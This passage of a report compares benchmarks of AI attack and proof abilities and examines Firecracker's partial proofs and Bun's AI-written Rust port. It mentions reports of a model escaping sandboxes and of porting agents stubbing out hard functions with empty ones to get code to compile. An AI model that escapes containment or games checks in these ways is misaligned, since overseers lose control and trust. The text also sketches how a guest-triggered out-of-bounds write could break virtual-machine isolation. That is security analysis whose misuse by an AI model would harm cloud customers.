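When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best agent succeeded on 11.9% of the tasks. A later version of the paper reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 scored 7.7%, or 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting. A web page titled *CyberGym* lists Anthropic's scores for its own models, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 83% in April.

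The jump from 22% to 51% is hard to interpret. Tech Jack Solutions, which compiles CyberGym scores, warns that the paper's results come from a subset of 300 tasks, and Anthropic also ran its own agent software. The rise from 51% to 83% is easier to interpret because one company tested its models on the full set.

Contamination, where a model's training data includes the benchmark's answers, could still explain part of the CyberGym results. Everything in CyberGym was public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues checked for contamination using 139 recent flaws and found no strong effect, but they tested models from 2025. A model trained in 2026 could have had information about every flaw in the benchmark in its training data.

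DARPA, the agency behind the helicopter trial, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting new flaws in real open-source programs. Each team built a system that had to find and patch the flaws without human help. To find a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, and a patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

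No model could have read about the planted flaws, but people invented them, and real flaws may be harder to find. The 77% is the combined result of seven systems, so it overstates what any one of them could do. The comparison between finding and patching is more reliable, because the same systems attempted both on the same code. They did better at finding than at patching, but the gap was much smaller than in Anthropic's disclosure record, where patches have to wait for volunteers.

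The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit. It estimates how long human experts would need for each of its cyber tasks, then works out the length of task that a model can usually complete. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend. The main proof benchmarks report only the share of tasks solved, which can't be compared with a doubling time.

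Newer attack tests are harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular ran the evaluation with OpenAI, which makes both models. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a real flaw into an attack, often by getting past the kind of protection that Anthropic left out of its Firefox test.

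### Writing proofs, and code with proofs

At the start of 2024, one of the best systems for proving theorems automatically was Baldur, which First, Rabe and colleagues had presented a few months earlier. Its language model wrote a whole proof at once and, if the proof assistant Isabelle rejected it, could use the error message to try to fix it. Together with an older tool, Thor, it proved 65.7% of 6,336 theorems. Many of the theorems were about mathematics, and people had written all the statements.

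DafnyBench is closer to software. It has 782 programs written in Dafny, each with its code and specification but with some of the proof hints removed. A model has to restore enough hints for the verifier to accept the program. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report that the best score by a single model rose from 68% for Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. They also highlight a rise to 96%, but that is the share of tasks that at least one of several models solved, so comparing it with the 68% exaggerates the progress.

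DafnyBench may also be contaminated, because some of its programs come from public GitHub repositories that may still hold the versions with all their hints. Tan adds that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can repair a bad specification or prove properties of a whole project.

Vericoding means having an AI write code together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a given specification. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, about half of them new, and tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. In one task, the model has to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. The specification does not mention carrying digits or any other method. It requires only that, for all valid lists a and b,

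    value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

The model gets five attempts at most tasks and sees the error messages from each failure. It succeeds if the verifier accepts its program and a script finds no known way of cheating, such as telling the verifier to assume what it should check.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
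| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many small proof steps, but in Lean the model has to write more of them itself. Bursuc and colleagues also think Lean's low score is mostly because models' training in Lean has been on mathematical theorems rather than on code.

The Verus score is probably the better guide to security. Dafny's whole numbers can grow without limit, so the rollover in the chat function could not occur in a typical Dafny solution. Verus works on Rust programs with fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to rule out rollover. Models did especially badly in Verus on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptographic libraries need. At least one model solved 48% of these in Dafny but only 5% in Verus, even with ten attempts each.

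Easy specifications inflate the scores. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages, so in about a quarter of the sampled successes the model had solved a different task from the intended one. They kept 4,006 Lean tasks out of the main results because those specifications were weaker, and the models solved 42% of them, compared with 27% of the others. The models had correctly proved what the specifications required, without cheating, much as Tan's model did when it returned zero cowbell boxes.

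Most tasks also need only a single function of under 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often, usually because the model could write the code but not prove it correct. A typical library has thousands of lines, and its functions depend on one another.

These results are from September 2025, and proving has improved a lot since. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the same month, reports that Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. A year later, DeepMind's agents wrote the libsignal proofs without supervision, and agents have now proved every theorem in the VeriContest benchmark. These achievements are more relevant to real software than the vericoding scores, but most were reported without a failure rate.

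### Which scores can be compared

| Date | Finding and fixing flaws | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | | Baldur with Thor: 66% of theorems |
| June 2024 | | DafnyBench: 68% |
| August 2024 | AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, all teams: 37% found, 25% patched | |
| June 2025 | CyberGym: 12% | |
| August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final, all teams: 77% found, 61% patched | |
| September 2025 | | DafnyBench: 89%; vericoding: Dafny 68%, Verus 31%, Lean 18% |
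| November 2025 | CyberGym: 51% | |
| February 2026 | CyberGym: 67% | |
| April 2026 | CyberGym: 83% | |
| September 2026 | Irregular's challenges: 38%, against 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| Autumn 2026 | | 123 libraries and libsignal: no failure rate |
| 2026 | | VeriContest: 100% |

The fairest comparisons are between models that attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. The rises in DafnyBench scores from 68% to 89% and in CyberGym scores from 51% to 83% roughly meet this standard. Both show that models improved, although contamination may have contributed to the gains.

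These scores are weak evidence of whether attack or proof is improving faster. The share of DafnyBench tasks that the best model failed fell from 32% to 11% in about 15 months. On CyberGym it fell from 49% to 17% in under five months. Both are roughly threefold reductions, and CyberGym's took about a third of the time, but the two periods hardly overlap, and models in general may have improved faster in the later one. DafnyBench also had little room left to show progress in proving by the time Mythos Preview reached 83% on CyberGym.

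Equal scores for attack and proof would still favor the attacker, who needs only one flaw, while the defender must prove every function safe. If a program has 20 functions and a model has an independent 80% chance of proving each one safe, it will prove all 20 only about 1% of the time. If another program has 20 flaws and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each, the attacker will find at least one about 99% of the time. This comparison overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the defender can retry failed proofs and keep the successful ones, and an unproved function may have no flaw. Even so, a score of 80% is very good for an attacker but only a start for a prover.

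Another choice is between the score of the best model and the combined score of several. The combined score is more relevant to an attacker or defender who can run nine models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test by Echo, a software security company, in which Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 searched the same three libraries. Of the 121 potential issues, 100 were each reported by a single model, and one was reported by all three. The models' findings differed partly because some reports were wrong. Of the 55 serious findings that Echo tested automatically, 42 held up. Each model also ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

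Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie concludes that a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. A finished proof, by contrast, holds whichever models attackers use.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) comes closest to testing both sides. In each of its 920 tasks, an agent finds a flaw in a real program, writes an input that triggers it and patches the code. A natural next step would be to have one agent try to crash the unpatched version of a program while another, with the same computing budget, tries to prove that no input can crash the patched version. Some provers would fail because the patched program still had other flaws, so scorers would have to credit finding a new crash as well as completing a proof.

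### Twenty-one old logic bugs

Most of the attack tests reward crashes, and vericoding tasks come with a specification, so neither measures whether an AI can work out what a program should do. Anthropic's experiment on logic bugs, published in December 2026, is the best test of that ability so far.

The logic-bug test used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, which handles PNG images, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Each bug made the program break one of its own rules without crashing. For a compression tool, such a rule might be that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back exactly the original.

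The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the pre-fix source code but not the patch. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run and got no score until the run ended. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input produced different results in the old and patched versions. They ran each method three times per bug, and one success was enough. In the blind trials the model had to work out the rule from the code, while in the informed trials the researchers gave it the rule.

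They compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about what could go wrong and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue step by step that the code obeys its rules, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails.
- In AI-assisted fuzzing, it sets up a fuzzer to search for inputs that break a rule.
- In symbolic execution, it uses a tool that runs the program on unknowns instead of particular values and calculates which inputs would lead to a bad result.

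| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Symbolic execution did worse than the table suggests. In the informed trials, the model had already found 13 of the bugs by reading the code, and symbolic execution confirmed only two of them. Anthropic concluded that the simplest methods worked best. But the test covered only 21 bugs from four projects, so the difference between 11 and 8 is too small to show that review is better than proof-style reasoning.

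Supplying the rule has a much larger effect. Proof-style reasoning missed 13 bugs in the blind trials and none in the informed ones, so the model missed them because it lacked the rule, not because it couldn't reason about the code. The vericoding results fit this. When Bursuc and colleagues added a plain-language description to tasks that already had a formal specification, the models did no better, presumably because the specification already contained the rule.

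A defender would not know which rule to supply. SQLite's developers, for example, don't know which of its thousands of rules the code breaks. A more realistic test would give the model fifty correct rules, only one of which the code violates. If the model still found nearly every bug, a project could protect itself by writing down its rules and having a model check the code against each one.

### Memory and newer models

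Newer models are better at working out the rules themselves. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), about a year after Opus 4.5.

Some of this improvement could come from models remembering the bugs. To test this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three, but also about as many that the researchers had invented, so its answers were probably guesses.

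Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other 12, so it did better on bugs that some model remembered. But Opus 4.5, which remembered none, also did better on the 12, finding four of them and only one of the nine. The recognised bugs may therefore be easier, and memory would explain only part of the gap. On the nine unrecognised bugs, scores rose from zero for Sonnet 4.5 to one for Opus 4.5 and five for Mythos 5.2. This is good evidence of real improvement, although nine bugs are too few to give a precise rate.

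This also casts some doubt on CyberGym. If recent models have memorized most of the older bugs in SQLite and image-png, they may have memorized many of CyberGym's flaws too, and the check that Wang and colleagues ran in 2025 can't rule that out. Testers could rerun that check on each new model, or use only flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

### Who can use the rule

The same reasoning helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker who works out that a program breaks one of its rules can test the idea with a single input, and a developer can use the same input to write a patch. In the benchmark runs, the models also found 316 other bugs in the old versions, according to an AI judge that checked the findings and removed duplicates. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

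Anthropic then looked for new bugs in current software. Code review found a flaw in Caliptra, which checks whether a chip's firmware is genuine. The flaw could let the chip run unverified firmware. Another flaw let a local macOS user gain full control of the computer. Both had patches by the time Anthropic published, but an attacker with a similar model could have found the flaws first.

Proof-style reasoning found more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler's checks. One of the Rust bugs let a program written entirely in safe Rust read memory it had already freed, which the compiler is supposed to prevent. Proofs about Rust source code, such as Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, rely on the compiler to enforce these rules. A compiler bug matters only if the verified code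 triggers it, which is unlikely for ordinary code. But other people's safety arguments depend on the verifier and the compiler being correct, so searching them for bugs is one of the most useful things a defender can do with these models.

Defenders also have an advantage the experiment did not measure, because developers often know what their program is supposed to do, while an outsider has to infer it from the code. Developers who write this down as rules can work in something like the informed condition, where Mythos 5 found 20 or 21 of the bugs. Attackers using the same model remain in the blind condition, where it found at most 11. Developers can then check every later version against the same rules and turn the most important ones into specifications for a proof.

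Publishing the rules would also help attackers, who could run the same checks on any version that users had not yet updated. Developers would therefore do best to check their code before publishing the rules. Most projects have never written their rules down, and doing so helps less as models improve. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs without any help.

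## Firecracker: what stays open when only part of a system is proved

Developers who prove that a program follows its most important rules usually leave the rest of it unproved. Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes this approach with Firecracker, an open-source program that runs customers' code in small virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The software inside a virtual machine is called the guest, and the real computer underneath is the host. *Firecracker*, the paper on the program's design, explains that when customers share a host, no customer's code may read or infer another's data or slow down another's code. Firecracker runs the AWS services Lambda and Fargate, so a flaw that let code escape its virtual machines could expose many companies at once. In April 2026 AWS patched a flaw found by Claude that might have allowed such an escape.

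### What Amazon's engineers proved

The engineers use Kani, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. The programmer writes a harness much like a fuzz test, except that each input stands for every possible value. Unlike in Lean, nobody has to write out a proof step by step. Kani turns the program and the property being checked into one large logical formula that has a solution only if some input breaks the property. If a solver finds a solution, the programmer gets a specific input that breaks the property. If the solver proves there is none, the property holds for every input the harness allows.

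Loops are the main difficulty. Kani has to copy out a loop's body as many times as the loop could run, unless the programmer supplies an invariant. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, give the example of a Firecracker function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, but Kani still had no answer after an hour. With an invariant it finished in about half a second. The solver couldn't handle the full property, though, so other code could rely only on the result being positive, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1.

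Firecracker had 27 harnesses in 2023 and has 34 now, and Kani runs them on every change to the code. They cover parts of two components. One is the rate limiter, which stops a guest from using more than its share of the disk or network. The guest receives tokens at a fixed rate and uses up one for each byte. Kani (2023), a post on the tool's own blog, describes a mistake in how the limiter counted time. If a guest receives two tokens every 3 nanoseconds, then after 11 nanoseconds it has received seven whole tokens. Those take 10.5 nanoseconds to accumulate, so half a nanosecond should carry over. The code rounded 10.5 down to 10 and carried over a whole nanosecond. By timing its requests, a guest could get up to 0.01% more than its limit. The engineers had already checked this code with a proof written by hand, which also contained a rounding mistake.

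The other component is the queue through which guest and host exchange data, following a standard called virtio. The guest writes its requests into an area of shared memory, and Firecracker writes its responses into a ring of slots there. Since the guest can put anything in that memory, the harness lets it contain any bytes. Kani proves that Firecracker notifies the guest of a response whenever one section of the standard requires it, and that the code involved doesn't crash or reach outside its memory. Kani (2022) describes an earlier proof of a simple property of how Firecracker's virtual disk reads requests that may be malicious.

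The harnesses exposed five bugs in the rate limiter and one in the queue code that let a guest crash Firecracker by placing part of a queue at a forbidden address. Tests and fuzzing had missed at least two of the six. These results are useful, but fair sharing and correct notifications are a small part of isolating customers from one another.

### The flaw that Claude found

Before a guest can use a virtual device, it tells Firecracker where the device's queue is and how many slots the queue has. Firecracker checks these settings when the guest activates the device. According to Anthropic's entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-5747, the guest could still change the queue's size afterwards.

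Suppose a guest sets up a response ring with 16 slots of 8 bytes each at the very end of its memory. Firecracker checks that all 128 bytes belong to the guest and activates the device. The guest then changes the size to 256. If Firecracker uses the new size without checking it, it will eventually write to slot 200, which starts 1,600 bytes into the ring and almost 1,500 bytes past the end of the guest's memory. Those bytes may belong to Firecracker itself. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a write outside the permitted memory after a guest changes the queue's settings, so the real flaw probably worked in a similar way. Rust normally prevents such writes, but its compiler does not fully check code marked as unsafe, which programmers often need for memory shared with a guest.

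The attacker needed full control of the guest, which somebody who rents a virtual machine often has. The attacker could then crash Firecracker and perhaps run code on the host, though running code also required something like a custom guest kernel. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. It affected only users who had switched on PCI transport, an optional way of connecting devices, and AWS said that none of its own services were affected.

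### Inside or outside the proved part?

The public record does not show whether any of Firecracker's harnesses covered the faulty code. It was probably outside them. The flaw first appeared in version 1.13.0, which came out after the 2023 account of the proofs, and the engineers have added only seven harnesses since then. The queue harness published in 2023 also could not have found it, because it fixes the size at 256 slots and assumes that the queue's layout is valid. What Kani proved, and what would have ruled out the flaw, are different statements:

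    proved:  if the queue's layout is valid, the notification code is correct
    needed:  whatever the guest does, the queue's layout stays valid

The chat function's proof had the same gap because it assumed that no message was longer than 1,500 bytes. The proof was correct, but something else had to guarantee the assumption. To close the gap in Firecracker, an engineer could write a harness that starts with an activated queue, lets the guest write any value to any setting, and checks that the layout is still valid. That is a fairly small job for a person or an AI system once somebody notices that the assumption needs a proof.

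The queue proof also does not cover a hostile guest that changes the shared memory while Firecracker is reading it. Kani does not model programs with several threads, as Delmas and colleagues acknowledge, so the harness allows the memory to contain anything at the start but not to change during the read. A real guest runs at the same time as Firecracker and could replace a number after Firecracker checks it but before Firecracker uses it.

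zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, expects attackers to study such assumptions. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* calls the edge of a proof a new security boundary and lists the ways it can fail. One is that the model excludes a value the attacker controls, which is what happened to the queue size in the 2023 harness. The company sells reviews of other people's proofs, but its list also matches what has gone wrong elsewhere. QEMU, another program that runs virtual machines, had a closely related flaw in 2026. According to QEMU's *virtio*, the note that accompanies the fix, the program reserved memory for a queue of the default size but accepted larger sizes from the guest. An AI system that has seen one of these flaws can look for the same pattern in every similar program.

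Fuzzing found two flaws in the Lean version of zlib from early 2026, and both were also outside the proof. One was in Lean's runtime and the other was in an unproved part of the library. A program that uses the library needs the runtime and the unproved code to be safe, as well as the proved core. The runtime flaw is more worrying because it could also affect Lean programs with much more complete proofs.

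### The weakest-link argument

According to the weakest-link argument, proving only part of a system does little good because attackers will use another part. zkSecurity writes that a project can fix 99% of its bugs and still be compromised through the one that remains.

Suppose a system has 50 components, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. If any one flaw is enough, then

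    chance that there is a way in = 1 − 0.95^n

where n is the number of unproved components. With all 50 unproved, the chance is 92%. Proving 40 of them lowers it to 40%. If the attacker must also break a second, independent layer that has a 20% chance of a usable flaw, each figure falls to a fifth.

| Components proved | One flaw is enough | Attacker must also break a second layer |
|---|---|---|
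| 0 | 92% | 18% |
| 20 | 79% | 16% |
| 40 | 40% | 8% |
| 45 | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

Partial proof is useful even if one flaw is enough, although the first proofs achieve little. The first 20 lower the chance from 92% to 78%, and the next 20 lower it to 40%.

The figures may overstate the benefit of proof, because they use 5% as the chance that a flaw exists. If a component has no flaw, an attacker can search it forever without success. In software with many flaws, his chance of finding one depends on how hard he looks. Suppose he has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in a component if he spends a fiftieth of his budget there, and each further fiftieth gives him another 5% chance. After the defender proves 40 of the 50 components, he can spend five times as much on each of the other ten. His chance in each rises to 23%, and his chance of finding at least one flaw is still 92%, because he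 has moved his whole budget to the unproved components.

Real systems are somewhere in between. Firefox, where new models keep finding more flaws, is probably closer to the pessimistic case. Firecracker, which is deliberately minimal, may be closer to the optimistic one. On 2 November, Anthropic's public list of identified flaws contained one for Firecracker and eleven for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may not have searched both equally hard and has not yet published everything it found.

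It also matters which components the defender proves. Suppose ten of the 50 read untrusted data and each have a 20% chance of a usable flaw, while the other 40 each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one usable flaw is 93%, almost the same as before. Proving the 40 safer components lowers it only to 89%, but proving the ten risky ones lowers it to 33%. A defender can therefore gain more from ten well-chosen proofs than from 40 chosen because they were easy. Amazon's engineers chose sensibly when they applied Kani to the virtio code, because a guest's data enters the host's software there.

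### When the attacker has to pass through the proof

The weakest-link argument assumes that the attacker can choose which component to attack. If he must get through all of them in turn, his overall chance of success is the product of his chances against each, and a complete proof of any one stops him however weak the others are. A proved kernel like seL4 helps because an attacker who has taken over one program has to get past the kernel to reach another.

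Many attacks need a long chain of steps. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Lang (2026), whose company ObjectSecurity sells software analysis tools, reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed the other seven even though it started with access to a small network that nobody was defending. If a proof had closed one step that the model could not avoid, all ten attempts would have failed.

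Firecracker has some protection of this kind. In production, a helper program called the jailer starts Firecracker with few privileges and a restricted view of the host. According to Firecracker's own documentation, filters also limit the requests each Firecracker thread can make to the host's operating system. An attacker who used the queue flaw to take over Firecracker would still have to escape these restrictions. This second layer lowers the chances in the right-hand column of the table.

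The layers have to be independent, however. The filters and the jailer both depend on the host's Linux kernel, which also contains KVM, the component Firecracker uses to run guests. A guest can attack KVM without going through Firecracker's queues. The processor is another shared weakness. Some processor flaws, such as the Spectre family, let one program infer another's data across a virtual machine's boundary. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* reports that Firecracker adds no protection against such attacks and relies entirely on the Linux kernels and the processor's firmware.

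Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw like this that gets an attacker past both layers. With 40 components proved, the attacker's chance of success is then 13% instead of 8%. With all 50 proved, it is 5% instead of zero, and more proofs about Firecracker would not reduce it. That would take proofs about KVM or the processor, though the owner could also avoid the problem by giving sensitive customers their own computers.

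### Other programs, passwords and staff

A proof that closes one route may send the attacker to another, so the defender's gain depends on what the next route costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking into a company through a software flaw costs a criminal $50,000, while tricking an employee into revealing a password costs $10,000. Criminals will mostly go for the password, and proving the software correct changes little. If AI lowers the cost of the software route to $1,000, the same proof raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $1,000 to $10,000, enough to deter a criminal who expects to make $5,000. Partial proof therefore becomes more valuable when AI makes software flaws cheaper to exploit, even if passwords remain easy to steal.

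Proving more about Firecracker would not protect against stolen passwords. A thief who logs in with a customer's password can read that customer's data without escaping from a virtual machine. DARPA's helicopter was also vulnerable to stolen credentials. An employee who can change the host's settings could also switch off protections that the proofs depend on. Defences include security keys, which are much harder to phish than passwords, and requiring two people to approve a dangerous change.

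An attacker does not always need to steal anything to get around strong cryptography. zkSecurity describes two attacks in 2026 on blockchain systems whose operators had not properly completed the one-time setup that their advanced cryptography depends on. In one, friendly hackers used the mistake to rescue about $1.5 million, and in the other an attacker took a small sum. zkSecurity says auditors usually leave the setup out of their reviews, though a simple request to an AI model finds the mistake immediately. A proof about the cryptographic code would normally have assumed a correct setup, so it would have missed the problem too.

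Forcing attackers onto another route can still reduce the harm. A stolen password usually opens one customer's account, and the thief has to start again for the next. A way out of Firecracker could expose every customer on the same computer and would work on any other computer with the same version and settings. However, AI may also make it easier to attack customers one at a time.

Attackers may also leave a well-defended company for a weaker one. zkSecurity says that attacks on smaller cryptocurrency projects are rising sharply, citing PeckShield, a blockchain security company that counted 16 hacks in January 2026 and a record 50 in August. August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's, so the average hack took less than $3 million. These figures fit the idea that criminals are turning to smaller targets, but they don't show that stronger defences drove them there. Few large projects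 have proofs that cover their whole systems, and cheaper attacks alone would make small targets worth attacking, as Murphy and Stone predicted for companies with weak security.

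## Bun: proofs for code that AI rewrites in days

Firecracker's flaw first appeared in a version released after its engineers had described their proofs. Some programs change far more between versions. In May 2026, AI agents translated all of Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another in 11 days. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so it sells the AI, owns the program and employs the person who gave this account of the translation.

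### How the agents ported it

Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, where programmers free memory themselves, as in C. JavaScript frees memory automatically, and Bun has to combine the two approaches. This led to a steady stream of memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would have caught. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or security flaws, so it would never have happened.

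Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out which Rust construct should replace each Zig pattern, and tried the method on three files. About 50 automated workflows, running up to 64 copies of Claude at once, then translated 1,448 files containing 535,496 lines. One agent wrote each change, and two others looked for faults in it. None of the code worked at first, so the agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, got the program to start, and worked through the failing tests. When they repeated a mistake, such as replacing difficult functions with empty ones when told to make the code compile, he changed their instructions instead of the code.

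The port took 11 days, and Sumner merged it on 14 May. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. The first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

### What checked the result

Bun's team checked the rewrite mainly with Bun's test suite, which makes about 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests are in TypeScript, so the same ones could run against both the original and the rewrite. After the merge, the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and fuzzed its parsers 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Sumner's account mentions no formal proof.

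Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but the question is fair. Part of the answer is that the tests were used during the port to check whether the new version behaved like the old one, rather than to find bugs. They could do that even if both versions shared some bugs, but they could only reveal differences in behaviour that somebody had thought to test. Sumner lists 19 known regressions that they missed, all since fixed.

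One bug came from a line that looks the same in both languages. It adds a file to a list and checks that the file landed in the expected position. Zig runs the whole line in every build, but Rust removes this kind of check, along with any code inside it, from release builds. The released program therefore never added the file, while the developers' own builds worked. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss this.

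A theorem about the translation would not have missed it. Theorem's rocq-dove already generates such statements for small programs. For Bun it would need an exception, because nobody wants to preserve the old version's memory errors:

    for every input on which the Zig version makes no memory error,
    the Rust version gives the same result

This would leave old logic bugs in place, but nobody would have to write a specification for each feature.

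For memory errors, the Rust compiler does some of a prover's work by checking the same fixed property every time it compiles the program, but it can't fully check code marked unsafe. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. In July about 4% of the code was inside such blocks. The audit also listed functions wrongly marked as safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one that could leave ordinary safe code holding a reference to memory the program had already freed. The compiler's guarantee for the other 96% therefore depends on people or AI agents having written the unsafe 4% correctly.

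### What a proof of Bun would take

The Rust version had about 780,000 lines in July. The table estimates the size of a proof from the ratios in three earlier projects. It assumes that agents write at the pace of the Fermat proof, 13 million lines in 11 days, and use as many tokens per line.

| Lines of proof per line of code | Length of proof | Time | Cost of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, as for seL4 | 18 million lines | 15 days | $200,000 |
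| 75, as for SafeJIT | 59 million lines | 50 days | $670,000 |
| 1,600, as for cJSON | 1.2 billion lines | almost 3 years | $14 million |

At seL4's ratio, proving Bun would cost about as much as porting it did. That is surely too optimistic, because seL4's designers built it to be provable. Bun uses several threads and contains JavaScriptCore, a large C++ JavaScript engine that a proof would have to cover or assume is correct. The cJSON ratio is probably too pessimistic, because that proof was about machine code and also covered much of the C standard library, which Bun's proof would need to cover only once.

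Even a 15-day proof would be out of date by the time it was finished. Piirainen, a disappointed user, counted 15,800 commits, or recorded changes, by Bun's main AI agent in one month of the summer and 790 by Sumner in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Many of the agent's commits may have been tiny, but at that pace it would have made nearly 8,000 more during the proof. Bun's announcement of version 1.4 (2026) reports fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3. Seven weeks later, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reported 166 more, along with a new type checker for TypeScript that is a port of another program.

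### How much code AI is adding elsewhere

Few projects change as fast as Bun, but others are speeding up too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical chief told them to use AI to double their output, measured as accepted code changes per engineer. They roughly reached the target in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of proposed changes as AI-written. The study compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months. The company put no limit on AI spending, so the gain is probably larger than most firms would see.

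The evidence from open-source projects is patchier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of proposed changes to public AI research code, a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) reports that Linux took in about 19,700 commits during the two-week window for new features in version 7.4, compared with 12,468 for version 7.0. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, attributed the record number partly to AI-assisted patches and partly to an expectation that 7.4 would receive long-term support.

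Review has not kept up. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but the same share of twice as many changes still means twice as many mistakes. That share is also a poor measure of security flaws, because developers mostly undo changes that visibly break something.

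Good measurements of the flaws in AI-written code are scarce. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, writes that the programs AI creates on request are generally full of vulnerabilities, but he gives one example and no data, and he wrote in April 2026, before the port of Bun. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite disagree about code quality. In one, developers rewrote AI agents' code more often than human code, while a controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder to maintain. Bun's own figures are encouraging, since version 1.4 fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig version, and the team knows of 19 that the port introduced. However, the 128 include faults as minor as miscoloured help text, and attackers look for flaws that aren't on either list.

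### Proving a moving target

Suppose a program has a million lines, all of them proved, and developers add or change 20% of it each year while deleting as much as they add. They have to prove or re-prove 200,000 lines a year to keep the whole program proved. That rate of change is modest. The codebase of the company in He and colleagues' study grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in a little over two years, or roughly 23% a year, not counting changes to existing lines.

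If the developers can prove only v lines a year, and a share c of the proved code changes each year, then

    lines proved next year = lines proved now × (1 − c) + v

Coverage stops rising when the yearly loss, c times the lines proved, equals v, so it settles at v ÷ c lines. The table shows this as a share of the million lines.

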